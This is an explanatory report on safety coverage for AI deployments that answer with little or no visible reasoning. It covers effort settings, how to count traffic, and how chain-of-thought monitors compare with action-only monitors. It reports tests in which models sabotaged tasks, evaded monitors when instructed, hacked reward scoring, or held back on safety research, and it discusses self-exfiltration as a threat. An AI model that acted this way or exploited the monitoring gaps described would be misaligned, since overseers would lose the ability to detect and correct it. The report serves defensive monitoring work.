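# Safety coverage of fast AI deployments that run without visible reasoning

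## What runs without visible reasoning, and which safeguards are at stake

Many products built on large language models, such as voice assistants, code editors and search pages, have to answer almost at once. They usually run the model in a fast mode, meaning any configuration in which it writes little or no reasoning before it replies. But several of the safeguards that AI companies have built since 2024 depend on the model reasoning in writing. In chain-of-thought monitoring, companies read the reasoning for signs of trouble. In deliberative alignment, they train the model to recall and work through written safety rules before it answers. In test-time checks, they use extra computation during the answer for a self-review or a second opinion. Anyone responsible for a fast deployment therefore needs to know which safeguards still work on its traffic and how much of that traffic they cover.

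### How a model answers, and what a chain of thought costs

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each a large batch of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The number of layers is the same however hard the token is to predict, which limits how much step-by-step computation can go into any single token.

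A chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer, lifts that ceiling, because each intermediate result becomes input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a measure on the ceiling. Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as a written token. Redwood Research, in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, estimates it for a standard model at roughly:

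depth ≈ layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model carries for each token, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a hypothetical but realistic model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160 elementary operations in a row. With a 500-token chain of thought, the same model can perform up to 500 times as many in a row, but any sequence longer than 5,160 has to pass through readable text somewhere. Redwood, a safety research group, puts every open-source reasoning model at 17,000 or below. This is somewhat reassuring for people protecting a fast deployment, because the limit that makes a model worse at hard problems when it answers immediately also limits how elaborate a plan it can form without writing it out.

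A chain of thought delays the answer because the reasoning usually comes first, and a model can process prompt tokens in parallel but must generate its own one at a time. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it bills as output. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, 300 reasoning tokens delay the answer by three seconds, and 20,000 delay it by more than three minutes.

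A model with a short time to first token (the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer) may still reason. OpenAI suggests that developers who need a quick start ask for a short preamble, which the model writes before reasoning at length.

### Three meanings of "no visible reasoning"

People say a model runs "without visible reasoning" when it does no reasoning, when it does only a little, or when it produces reasoning that some people cannot read. These cases call for different safeguards.

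The clearest case is a model with its reasoning switched off. Most providers now offer a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much chain of thought a model writes. OpenAI's settings are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though few models accept all of them. At "none", the model writes no chain of thought. This was the default for GPT-5.1, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of developer documentation. OpenAI recommends "none" for latency-critical work and lists voice, fast information retrieval and classification as common uses.

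The option is disappearing from the top of the range. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Both GPT-6.2 models reject it too. The hosting company Tinfoil documents the same restriction for two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which always reason, so that "low" is the lightest setting a developer can get for GLM-5.3. (OpenAI also offers a service option under the name Fast mode. It speeds up the API, works with Astra, and has nothing to do with switching reasoning off.)

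A short chain of thought is easy to mistake for none, as happened with GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI states in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards at release, that it deploys the model "at a low reasoning effort". OpenAI also ran the model at the xhigh reasoning setting to find the upper limit of its hacking ability, so the model can reason when the setting allows. Yet Toback (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a Duke University blog post, contrasted it with the Thinking model, "which pauses to reason". Three months earlier, The Decoder had described GPT-5.2 Instant, an earlier model in the same line, as "the model without reasoning steps" in *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

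OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) had already described an Instant model with adaptive reasoning "that lets it decide when to think before responding". The press description is thus a fair account of how Instant feels to use, but a poor guide to what a monitor could read, because one request may produce a few lines of reasoning and the next none. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't report how long the reasoning chains are or how many replies come without one.

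The meaning of "Instant" has since changed again. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests safety at the lowest deployed reasoning setting, "like in instant", because most usage falls there. By December, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Instant was the lowest position on a thinking-level control, and the model behind it depended on the customer's plan. Business customers also have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected, so the product label does not settle how much reasoning takes place.

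In some deployments the model reasons, but the developer cannot read the reasoning. OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning through its API. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves receive encrypted blocks that they can pass back with the next request but cannot read. Some intermediaries, such as the cloud platform Vercel, also let developers leave reasoning out of the response. Vercel warns that this "doesn't turn off internal reasoning". A provider that can read the chain of thought can still monitor it, but a developer without access has to rely on the provider's monitoring or have no monitoring of the reasoning.

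OpenAI does give developers a count of reasoning tokens with each response. Logging that count is the simplest way to find out whether a product's model wrote no chain of thought (a count of zero) or wrote one that the developer can't see (a count of a few thousand, for example).

Some computation is hidden from the provider as well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents evidence that current frontier models can carry out consequential computation "with no interpretable trace in their output tokens". The fixed stack of layers in an ordinary model still limits this computation.

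Opaque recurrence would remove that bound. In each round of it, the model feeds its internal numbers back through its layers instead of writing a token. Five hundred rounds in the 60-layer model above would allow about 2.6 million operations in a row without producing any readable text.

Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues consider it an open question whether leading models will go this way (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). There is some cause for concern, because OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture having contributed. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish externally verified depth figures for their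 models. If fast deployments used opaque recurrence, a count of zero reasoning tokens would no longer mean that the model had done only a little work before answering.

### Short of time or short of money

Some deployments have to be fast because someone is waiting for the output. A caller assumes the line has dropped after two seconds of silence, a code completion is useless once the programmer has typed past it, and a summary above live search results has to appear with the results. The network, the model and every safety check together have to fit within the product's latency budget, the longest delay it can tolerate.

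Other deployments are fast because reasoning tokens cost money. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT fell back to Instant when users ran out of credits for heavier models, which happened especially often on the free tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a "mini" version of each model takes over once a user reaches a usage limit. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT in December 2026 offers the Medium and High thinking levels only on paid plans, while people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" option for harder questions. A student on the free plan and a Plus subscriber may ask the same question and be equally willing to wait, and price explains most of the difference in what they get. Cost is an even clearer reason when an overnight job sorts a million documents at effort "none", since nobody is waiting for the results.

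When cost is the constraint, an operator can spend more on safety checks, such as a larger classifier, a second opinion, or a few hundred tokens of reasoning on doubtful requests. Spending more doesn't help when latency is the constraint and a check that must finish before the answer starts takes longer than the time available. OpenAI warns developers that its misuse classifiers for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer mid-stream for several seconds while they review it. The pause is a small annoyance in a typed chat but more disruptive on a phone call, where the caller hears silence.

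Many products fall somewhere in between. People who choose Instant in ChatGPT like quick replies, but most would probably accept a short delay on the rare question that looks dangerous. Their tolerance for delay is worth measuring before anyone rejects a safety check as too slow.

### Four layers of protection, and what coverage means

The protections around a deployed model fall into four layers.

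- **Safety training** shapes the model itself, so that it refuses a dangerous request or answers it only at a harmless level of detail.
- **Checks on the reasoning** have a person or a second model read the chain of thought for signs of harmful or deceptive behaviour.
- **System-level safeguards** sit outside the model; typical ones are classifiers, models that label a request or an answer as allowed or disallowed and can block it.
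- **Action against accounts** works across many conversations, as when the provider restricts or bans a user who keeps trying to get dangerous help.

OpenAI lists refusal training, automated monitors that interrupt harmful conversations, "actor level enforcement" and security controls as safeguards against biological risks in GPT-5.5 Instant. The list does not include checks on the model's reasoning.

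A fast mode affects some layers of safeguards more than others. Checks on the model's reasoning have nothing to examine when the model writes none. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended these checks as a promising addition to other safeguards, but warned that even when reasoning is visible, they miss some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Safety training is harder to judge. Its effects are part of the model, so they are present on every request. But OpenAI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and earlier cards, credits reasoning with helping its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. Testing is needed to determine how much of that benefit remains when the model answers immediately.

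Classifiers that read requests and answers can work without a chain of thought, but they take time to run. Acting against an account takes hardly any time, but the provider must be able to tell users apart, and a developer's product may send thousands of people's requests through one account. OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each end user.

Coverage is the share of a deployment's traffic on which a given safeguard works against a given kind of harm. A safeguard covers a request only if it runs on that request, has the material it needs there, and targets the harm in question. OpenAI's real-time classifiers for GPT-5.6 look for cyber and biological misuse, so they could run on every request and still provide no coverage for encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI says its misalignment monitoring for Astra, which is meant to catch misbehavior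 by the model itself, applies to all tool-using work in the external deployment. That commitment doesn't include chat replies that call no tools, though the model can also do less damage in those replies.

A safeguard needs both coverage and recall, which is the share of harmful cases a check catches within the traffic it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of requests to a product run with no chain of thought. A monitor that reads the reasoning can cover at most 20% of the traffic. If its recall there is 90%, it catches 18% of all harmful requests. A classifier that reads every answer catches 60% of them, even though its recall is only 60%.

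The calculation assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly between fast and slow traffic. An attacker who can choose the setting will choose the one with fewer checks, so the monitor's real share drops below 18%.

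## Counting the traffic that gets a fast answer

An operator has to replace the 80% in that example with a measured figure. The request logs usually contain the data. Choosing the unit to count is harder, because the same traffic can look mostly fast or mostly reasoned depending on the unit.

### One product in four units

Suppose a chat product receives 1,000 requests, where a request is one call to the model. On 100 of them, the model reasons first and writes 5,000 tokens each, counting both the chain of thought and the answer. On the other 900, it answers immediately in 400 tokens each. Requests with reasoning are then 10% of all requests, but they produce 500,000 of the 860,000 tokens the model writes, or 58%.

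Many usage statistics add the tokens a model reads to the tokens it writes. If every prompt in the example is 2,000 tokens long, the reasoned share falls to 24%. Other statistics count people. If the 1,000 requests come from 200 people, and 50 of them use reasoning at least once, the share is 25%.

| Unit | Reasoned | Fast | Reasoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Tokens written | 500,000 | 360,000 | 58% |
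| Tokens read and written | 700,000 | 2,160,000 | 24% |
| People, by whether they used reasoning at least once | 50 | 150 | 25% |

The request is usually the right unit for safety coverage, because even a 400-token answer is long enough to contain a dangerous instruction. A monitor of the reasoning would miss the 900 of every 1,000 answers that go out without visible reasoning, but someone who saw only the 58% would think it could cover more than half of the product. Tokens are the right unit for a computing bill, and people for judging how many accounts a ban policy affects.

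Converting between requests and tokens takes one formula. Let *p* be the reasoned share of requests, *R* the average number of tokens in a reasoned request and *F* the average in a fast one:

reasoned share of tokens = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

When the token share is one half, this gives p = F ÷ (F + R). With the lengths above, half of the tokens would correspond to about 7% of requests, or to 33% if reasoned requests were only twice as long as fast ones. A published token share is therefore of little use for estimating coverage without the average lengths.

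When people use agents, a "request" can mean either a user's message or a single call to the model. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug sends one message, but the agent may call the model 40 times before it finishes, with long reasoning on some calls and none on others. Both counts are worth keeping, along with an identifier that links each call to the message that triggered it. Otherwise a few long agent tasks can outweigh thousands of ordinary chats in the figures.

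### Taking the count from the logs

The count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI returns with each response is the best field to sort on. The obvious alternatives have all become unreliable.

Sorting traffic by effort setting can miss replies produced without reasoning. In *Gpt-5.2-chat-latest vs. gpt-5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes a chat model that accepted only the "medium" effort setting but seemed to bill for no reasoning unless the prompt pushed it to reason. The user posted an example in which the prompt did lead to reasoning, and 128 of the 493 output tokens were reasoning tokens. An operator sorting by setting would have counted all of this model's traffic as medium effort, including the replies with no chain of thought. This is one person's experiment on an older model, but anyone can repeat it on a current one with a few dozen requests.

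Model names used to help identify which traffic got a fast answer, when ChatGPT had separate Instant and Thinking models. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users have had a single model for both instant responses and deeper reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The free plan works similarly, with a Think button that gives the same small model more time.

A fast response also doesn't show that a model answered without reasoning. OpenAI announced in its October *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that GPT-6 can begin answering while it continues to think or use tools, and then add further findings. A reply that starts within half a second may therefore have a long chain of thought behind its second half. This is awkward for the operator because the first part of the answer reaches the user before the reasoning is complete.

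A workable log records the reasoning-token count for every call and groups the calls afterwards into zero, short and long. The boundary between short and long depends on how much text a monitor needs, so the raw counts are worth keeping. If an intermediary removes the count, the call belongs in a fourth group, "unknown". Treating missing counts as zero would overstate the share of fast calls, and leaving those calls out could distort it in either direction.

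Some calls are easy to overlook because no user asked for them. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a beta feature that predicts the user's next message and offers it in the message box. OpenAI doesn't charge these predictions against usage limits during the beta, so a count based on usage allowances would miss them. Code completion poses the same problem on a larger scale, because an editor may request a suggestion at every pause in typing and discard most of them. The suggestions that appear on screen matter most for harm to users, but every generated suggestion adds to the load on a classifier, including those the editor discards.

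Even an operator with a strict privacy policy can count this traffic, because nobody has to read users' conversations. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. They had no access to the text of prompts or answers, and used records of each request: the model, the token counts, the delay, whether the user cancelled, and whether the request involved tools.

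An operator should also calculate the fast share among requests that classifiers flagged or users reported, since attackers may seek out the fast setting. This count is the most useful for safety, though unlike the others it requires some knowledge of content. Suppose 270 of 300 flagged requests ran with no chain of thought. That is 90%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points for chance. If the share across all traffic is 75%, harmful requests are concentrating in traffic that the reasoning monitor cannot check. The flagged sample is biased because it contains only what somebody caught, but that bias alone would be hard-pressed to explain so large a gap.

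### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT

Outsiders have no such logs, and for ChatGPT they have to make do with a few remarks from OpenAI.

The most specific figures come from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. Willison (2025) quoted the post on his blog. Altman wrote that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison thought the low starting figures showed how few people had ever used the old model menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, the earlier default.

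These are shares of people, and the share of messages could be much lower or higher. Imagine 100 free users who each send ten messages a day. If the seven who use reasoning do so for a single message each, reasoning accounts for 0.7% of messages. If they use it for everything, it accounts for 7%. If those seven instead send 40 messages a day, all with reasoning, it accounts for 23%, and more than three quarters of messages still get a fast answer. The free-tier figure doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

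The share of users who use reasoning also depends on whether it is measured daily or weekly. Suppose all users are active every day and 7% of them use reasoning on any given day. If each user has an independent 7% chance each day, about 40% will use it at least once in a week. If the same people use it every day, the weekly figure stays at 7%. In the first case, a company could honestly report either 7% or 40%, and a reader who didn't notice the period would draw very different conclusions about how common reasoning is.

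Altman's figures are also old. Willison posted them three days after OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5, so the higher ones probably reflect the first days of the launch. In that card, OpenAI described the fast model as the one that "answers most questions", again without a number. At launch, a router, which chose a model for each question, sent some questions to the reasoning model without the user asking. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed this automatic switching for free users that December, so the 7% comes from an arrangement that no longer exists.

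The system card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 gives more recent evidence. In it, OpenAI says it chose its test settings "to capture performance for the vast majority of usage". OpenAI has the logs, and the admission doesn't flatter it, so there's little reason to doubt the direction of the claim. But OpenAI doesn't say whether "usage" means messages, people or tokens, and gives no percentage. The card came out on the day the new models launched, so it must rely on how people had used earlier models or on a forecast. The statement covers the versions built for ChatGPT's chat and leaves out Codex and ChatGPT Work (the section for longer tasks), which kept the July versions.

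The "vast majority" is an estimate of traffic with little or no reasoning, because a low setting can still allow some, as with GPT-5.5 Instant. The share with no reasoning at all is smaller by an unknown amount. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which may include a newer statement of this kind.

For some decisions, the missing percentage hardly matters. If 95% of traffic were fast instead of 80%, the reasoning monitor in the earlier example would catch 4.5% of harmful requests instead of 18%. Either way, it cannot be the main protection for a consumer chat product. The exact share matters later, for sizing a classifier or working out how many conversations a slower model could take over. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, so even if each sent only one message a week, each percentage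 point would be ten million messages a week.

### Who gets reasoning without asking

Default settings provide a second way to estimate this traffic, because most people don't change them. Commenting on the August update, The Decoder wrote that users had largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher and doubted that a five-position slider would do better. If that is right, the slider's default position determines whether most traffic gets a fast answer.

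Free users get a fast answer by default. They can send unlimited everyday messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, and have to press Think when they want the model to spend longer on a question. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model these users get. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the free and Go plans in its help article on ChatGPT's models, but lists GPT-6 Luna for both plans in its release notes for 7 October 2026, with the rollout starting the next day. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported the same change, based on the company's announcement. The dated announcement is the better guide, and the help article seems only partly updated, so free users now most likely get GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't say on either page whether ChatGPT runs it for them with reasoning off or at a low setting.

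Paying users set reasoning effort with a slider. Plus subscribers can choose Instant, Medium or High, and the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans add Extra High and a Pro level. GPT-6 Sol handles everything up to Extra High, and the larger GPT-6 Astra handles the Pro level. When GPT-6 arrived, users of the latest model kept their previous effort setting, so a subscriber who moved the slider up in August may still be using long reasoning for every trivial question in October. A large share of a paid plan's traffic could therefore use reasoning even if few people move the slider in a given week.

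Whether Instant still switches to thinking by itself depends on the plan:

- **Free and Go.** Automatic switching ended in December 2025, and the Think button leaves the choice to the user.
- **Business.** The setting for automatic thinking, called "Higher intelligence", means that two companies on the same plan can have quite different traffic.
- **Plus and Pro.** OpenAI says that the setting is not available on the ChatGPT website and directs people to the model picker. This suggests a manual choice, though OpenAI doesn't rule out automatic switching in so many words.

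Usage limits can also reduce the amount of reasoning. OpenAI moves people on the $200 Pro plan from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking once they use up their weekly allowance. If other products have similar limits, the share of answers that use reasoning could fall towards the end of each allowance period. A count over one or two days would miss that, so it is better to measure at least one full period.

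None of this applies to Claude, Gemini or the AI answers in Google Search, because Anthropic and Google set their own defaults and limits. Someone protecting a product built on their models should check the current documentation for whether reasoning is on by default, whether the developer can turn it off, and whether the response includes a count of reasoning tokens.

### Developers, voice and code completion

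Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models handled more than half of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, which carries traffic from developers, by late 2025, up from almost none at the start of that year. Comparing this with OpenAI's "vast majority" does not necessarily show that developers use reasoning far more than ChatGPT's users do.

Most requests may well go to reasoning models, but the study can't establish this because it measures tokens rather than requests. Its token volumes include prompts and outputs, and the outputs include reasoning tokens. A long document pasted into a reasoning model therefore counts towards the reasoning half, although the model only read it. If the 100 reasoned requests in the earlier example of 1,000 were coding tasks with 20,000-token prompts, and the 900 fast ones kept their 2,000-token prompts, reasoning would account for 54% of all tokens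 but only 10% of requests.

The study also sorts traffic by model, so a call to a reasoning model with its effort set to the minimum counts as reasoning traffic even if the model wrote no chain of thought. This is a serious flaw for a safety count, because a monitor that reads reasoning cannot cover those calls.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual as well. They include developers and individual users who, unlike someone who opens ChatGPT, pick a model from more than 300 for each request. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and coding and creative roleplay were both prominent. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on large-scale use. It is reasonable to treat its data as good evidence of a trend among people who choose their models, but weak evidence about products where someone else has chosen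 the model. The data stop in November 2025, a year and several model generations ago.

OpenRouter records token counts for each generation, so it could publish a better measure by reporting the share of requests with zero reasoning tokens, broken down by model and type of task. That would be the closest thing yet to a public count of the developer traffic that gets a fast answer.

A single voice conversation can mix fast and reasoned replies. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that ChatGPT Voice, which runs on a speech model called GPT-Live, can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it has to search or work through a harder question. Suppose a half-hour call has 60 spoken replies and GPT-Live passes four of them to Astra. Counting by conversation would classify the whole call as reasoned, even though 56 of the replies (93%) were fast. The reply is the unit to use, because a caller can hear something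 harmful in any of the 60.

The same announcement gives the only voice figures in OpenAI's release notes for that month, which are daily caps of three hours for Plus and 15 hours for the $100 Pro plan, with no limit on the $200 plan. Nobody can derive traffic from these caps, because users with a three-hour cap could average two minutes a day. Code completion is even harder to estimate from outside, because the number of model calls depends on how often each editor requests suggestions. Estimates for both products, and for API calls with reasoning switched off, should start with the company's own logs.

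## Monitoring a model that leaves no chain of thought

Counting the fast requests shows how many a reasoning monitor cannot cover. How much protection those requests lose depends on the type of harm. A monitor can recognise instructions for making a toxin by reading only the answer, but it may need the reasoning to tell a deliberate error from an accidental one.

### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

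The monitor is usually a second language model. For each request, it receives the user's prompt, the first model's chain of thought and often its actions, along with a question such as whether the first model went beyond what the user authorised. It returns a label or a suspicion score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the answer, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review.

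The chain of thought is useful evidence because of how companies train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the reward normally depends on the final answer or action, not on the text before it. A model can therefore state a plan to cheat in its chain of thought, even though a grader would mark down an answer that announced the same plan. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring.

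*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes this as a kind of reuse. Training shapes the text to help the model earn its reward, and the monitor then uses the same text to predict the model's behaviour. This works only if the text happens to keep the details the monitor needs. Pressure for speed can remove those details. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising long reasoning during training might lead a model to skip important steps.

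*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts unwritten reasoning among the primary ways monitoring fails. A model can also plan a safe reply and then produce a harmful one, a failure the paper leaves to separate tests. Monitoring therefore has to cover the answer even when the model writes out plenty of reasoning.

### What is left to read

Without a chain of thought, a monitor can still use the request, the answer, any tool calls with their results, and the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes to produce each token). OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra compare three kinds of monitor. A reasoning-only monitor reads the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, the outputs and the tool use. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI runs in production, reads both the reasoning and the actions. When the model writes no reasoning,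 a full-context monitor reads only what an action-only monitor does, which in a chat without tools is the question and the reply.

OpenAI's tests indicate that a model's actions alone are enough to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour. A command that wipes a customer database, for example, looks bad whatever the model was thinking. Misbehaviour is harder to identify when the actions could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on AI safety research. It would be hard to tell from the model's actions whether it was holding back or lacked the ability.

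A model produces activations for every reply, so a small classifier called an activation probe can read them whether or not the model reasons in text. But only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so most developers who use a model through an API can't use probes.

Developers may also have nothing to read even when the model did reason. OpenAI's API can return summaries of the reasoning, but when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, it found up to 80% of the summaries missing. A monitor that uses these summaries should record a missing one as "unknown", just as a log should for a missing token count.

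### Monitors with and without the reasoning

The clearest numbers come from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026. Its test suite includes 263 sabotage-detection cases in two versions. The monitor model receives an agent's actions and chain of thought in one version, and only the actions in the other. The detection threshold allows each monitor to flag 1.5% of harmless cases.

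| Model acting as monitor | Caught with reasoning and actions | Caught with actions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 54% |

Removing the reasoning raised the share of sabotage that the monitors missed from 1% to about 45%. The two monitors differed by two points, but chance alone could move a result on 263 cases by about six. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, but it was no better on this one. This suggests that the missing evidence limited the monitors, and that a more capable monitor wouldn't make up for it. However, both monitors had to answer immediately, and one with time to reason might catch some of the cases they missed.

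If 80% of a product's requests run with no chain of thought, rates like these would give an overall recall of about 64% (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 55%). This is a rough estimate, because the agents in these cases had reasoned in writing and the test then withheld that text from the monitor. A model that never reasons may sabotage more clumsily and so be easier to catch, or it may be unable to sabotage at all.

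OpenAI's own evidence covers more kinds of behaviour, using a test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). Astra carries out a task, a second model answers a question about what Astra did, and a grader supplies the true answer. Some tests change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the second model judges whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In others, it identifies which steps Astra took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether Astra's output has a certain property, such as cheating on the scoring.

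The score, called g-mean², combines two kinds of accuracy:

g-mean² = share of true cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI found, as Guan and colleagues had, that detection generally improves as the chain of thought gets longer. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) for the same advantage. Detection therefore tends to weaken as reasoning gets shorter, well before it disappears entirely.

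Upgrading to a new model can also leave a monitor with less reasoning to read, even if the settings stay the same. At medium effort, Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. It scores lower on almost every test of what a monitor can learn from the reasoning. In three of the tests, including one on sabotage, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares longer chains of equal length. Much of the decline therefore comes from Astra writing less. An operator who upgrades a model and leaves the effort at "medium" should count the reasoning tokens again.

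Action-only monitoring, by contrast, worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers part of that improvement real. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or other change that had influenced them. This is encouraging for fast deployments, because a monitor can get from such answers some of the information that the reasoning would have provided. However, OpenAI measured this with reasoning switched on, and it may not hold in a fast mode.

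When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra escaped reasoning-only monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, particularly at low reasoning effort. However, a sensitive monitor that also read Astra's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage.

This does not necessarily contradict the advantage of reading the reasoning, because the two sets of tests pose different problems. The sabotage tests involved actions such as disabling a monitoring system, which leave traces in the tool calls. In Guan and colleagues' suite, the monitor often has to determine why a model gave an answer, which the answer alone may not reveal. Operators with access to the reasoning can test how much their monitor depends on it by removing the chain of thought from past cases with known verdicts, running the monitor again and comparing recall for each type of harm.

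### The argument that serious harm needs written reasoning

There is a good argument that fast deployments lose less than these figures suggest, and it starts from the limit on how much a model can compute without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* sets out the case, which runs as follows:

1. Because of that limit, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written text.
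2. Models learn language from human writing and by default use the chain of thought much as people would, so a person can follow it.
3. Many of the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging research unnoticed, probably require a long series of steps.
4. A model attempting one of them must therefore either write its reasoning where a monitor can read it, or fail.

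In a fast mode the monitor has nothing to read, but the model should still fail.

An OpenAI test supports the first step. OpenAI gave Astra software tasks and asked it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem at the same time. The problems were hard enough to need between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant maths detected it every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need a chain of thought. That is reassuring about long plans, but the remaining risk is in the kind of work that fast modes do.

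Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't need to. They consider it unclear how much of monitoring's past success came from each. Switching reasoning off removes propensity altogether. A model that would have mentioned in passing that it was about to overstep its instructions no longer has anywhere to do so, and the argument from necessity doesn't help here because the act was easy enough to do without written reasoning.

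A fast model with no chain of thought still writes answers and tool calls, and this text feeds into its later computation just as a chain of thought would. An agent with reasoning switched off could therefore work through a long plan over 40 tool calls. These steps would be readable, but each may look harmless alone, so a monitor should receive the whole sequence.

One reader of the September post worried that Astra could repeat short bursts of hidden planning any number of times during a long task. Repetition helps less than it might seem, because an ordinary model can build a longer chain of reasoning on the end result of one burst only through the text it writes. This limits what the model can work out in secret, but the text may be a short, innocent-looking action, so a monitor might not recognise the planning behind it.

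### How much models can do without writing

The argument depends on the limit to how much a model can reason without writing, which researchers measure with a no-chain-of-thought time horizon. They collect tasks, estimate how long each takes a person, and make the model answer immediately. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on easy maths problems without chain of thought, and that this horizon was doubling about every nine months. The minutes are approximate because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long the problems would take a typical maths competition entrant. UK AISI measured OpenAI's models on competition maths, and the September post used a mixture of maths, puzzles, code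 and other tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Horizon without a chain of thought | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy maths | 3.5 minutes | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.5 | Mixed | 3 minutes (range 0.84 to 62) | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition maths | 3.6 minutes | UK AISI, reported by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition maths | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI, reported by OpenAI |
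| GPT-6 Astra | Mixed | Probably 15 to 40 minutes (range 8 to 60) | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* |

Going from 3.5 to 30.9 minutes takes a little more than three doublings. At Greenblatt's pace, that would have taken until early 2028, but Astra came out in September 2026. The September post's team had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

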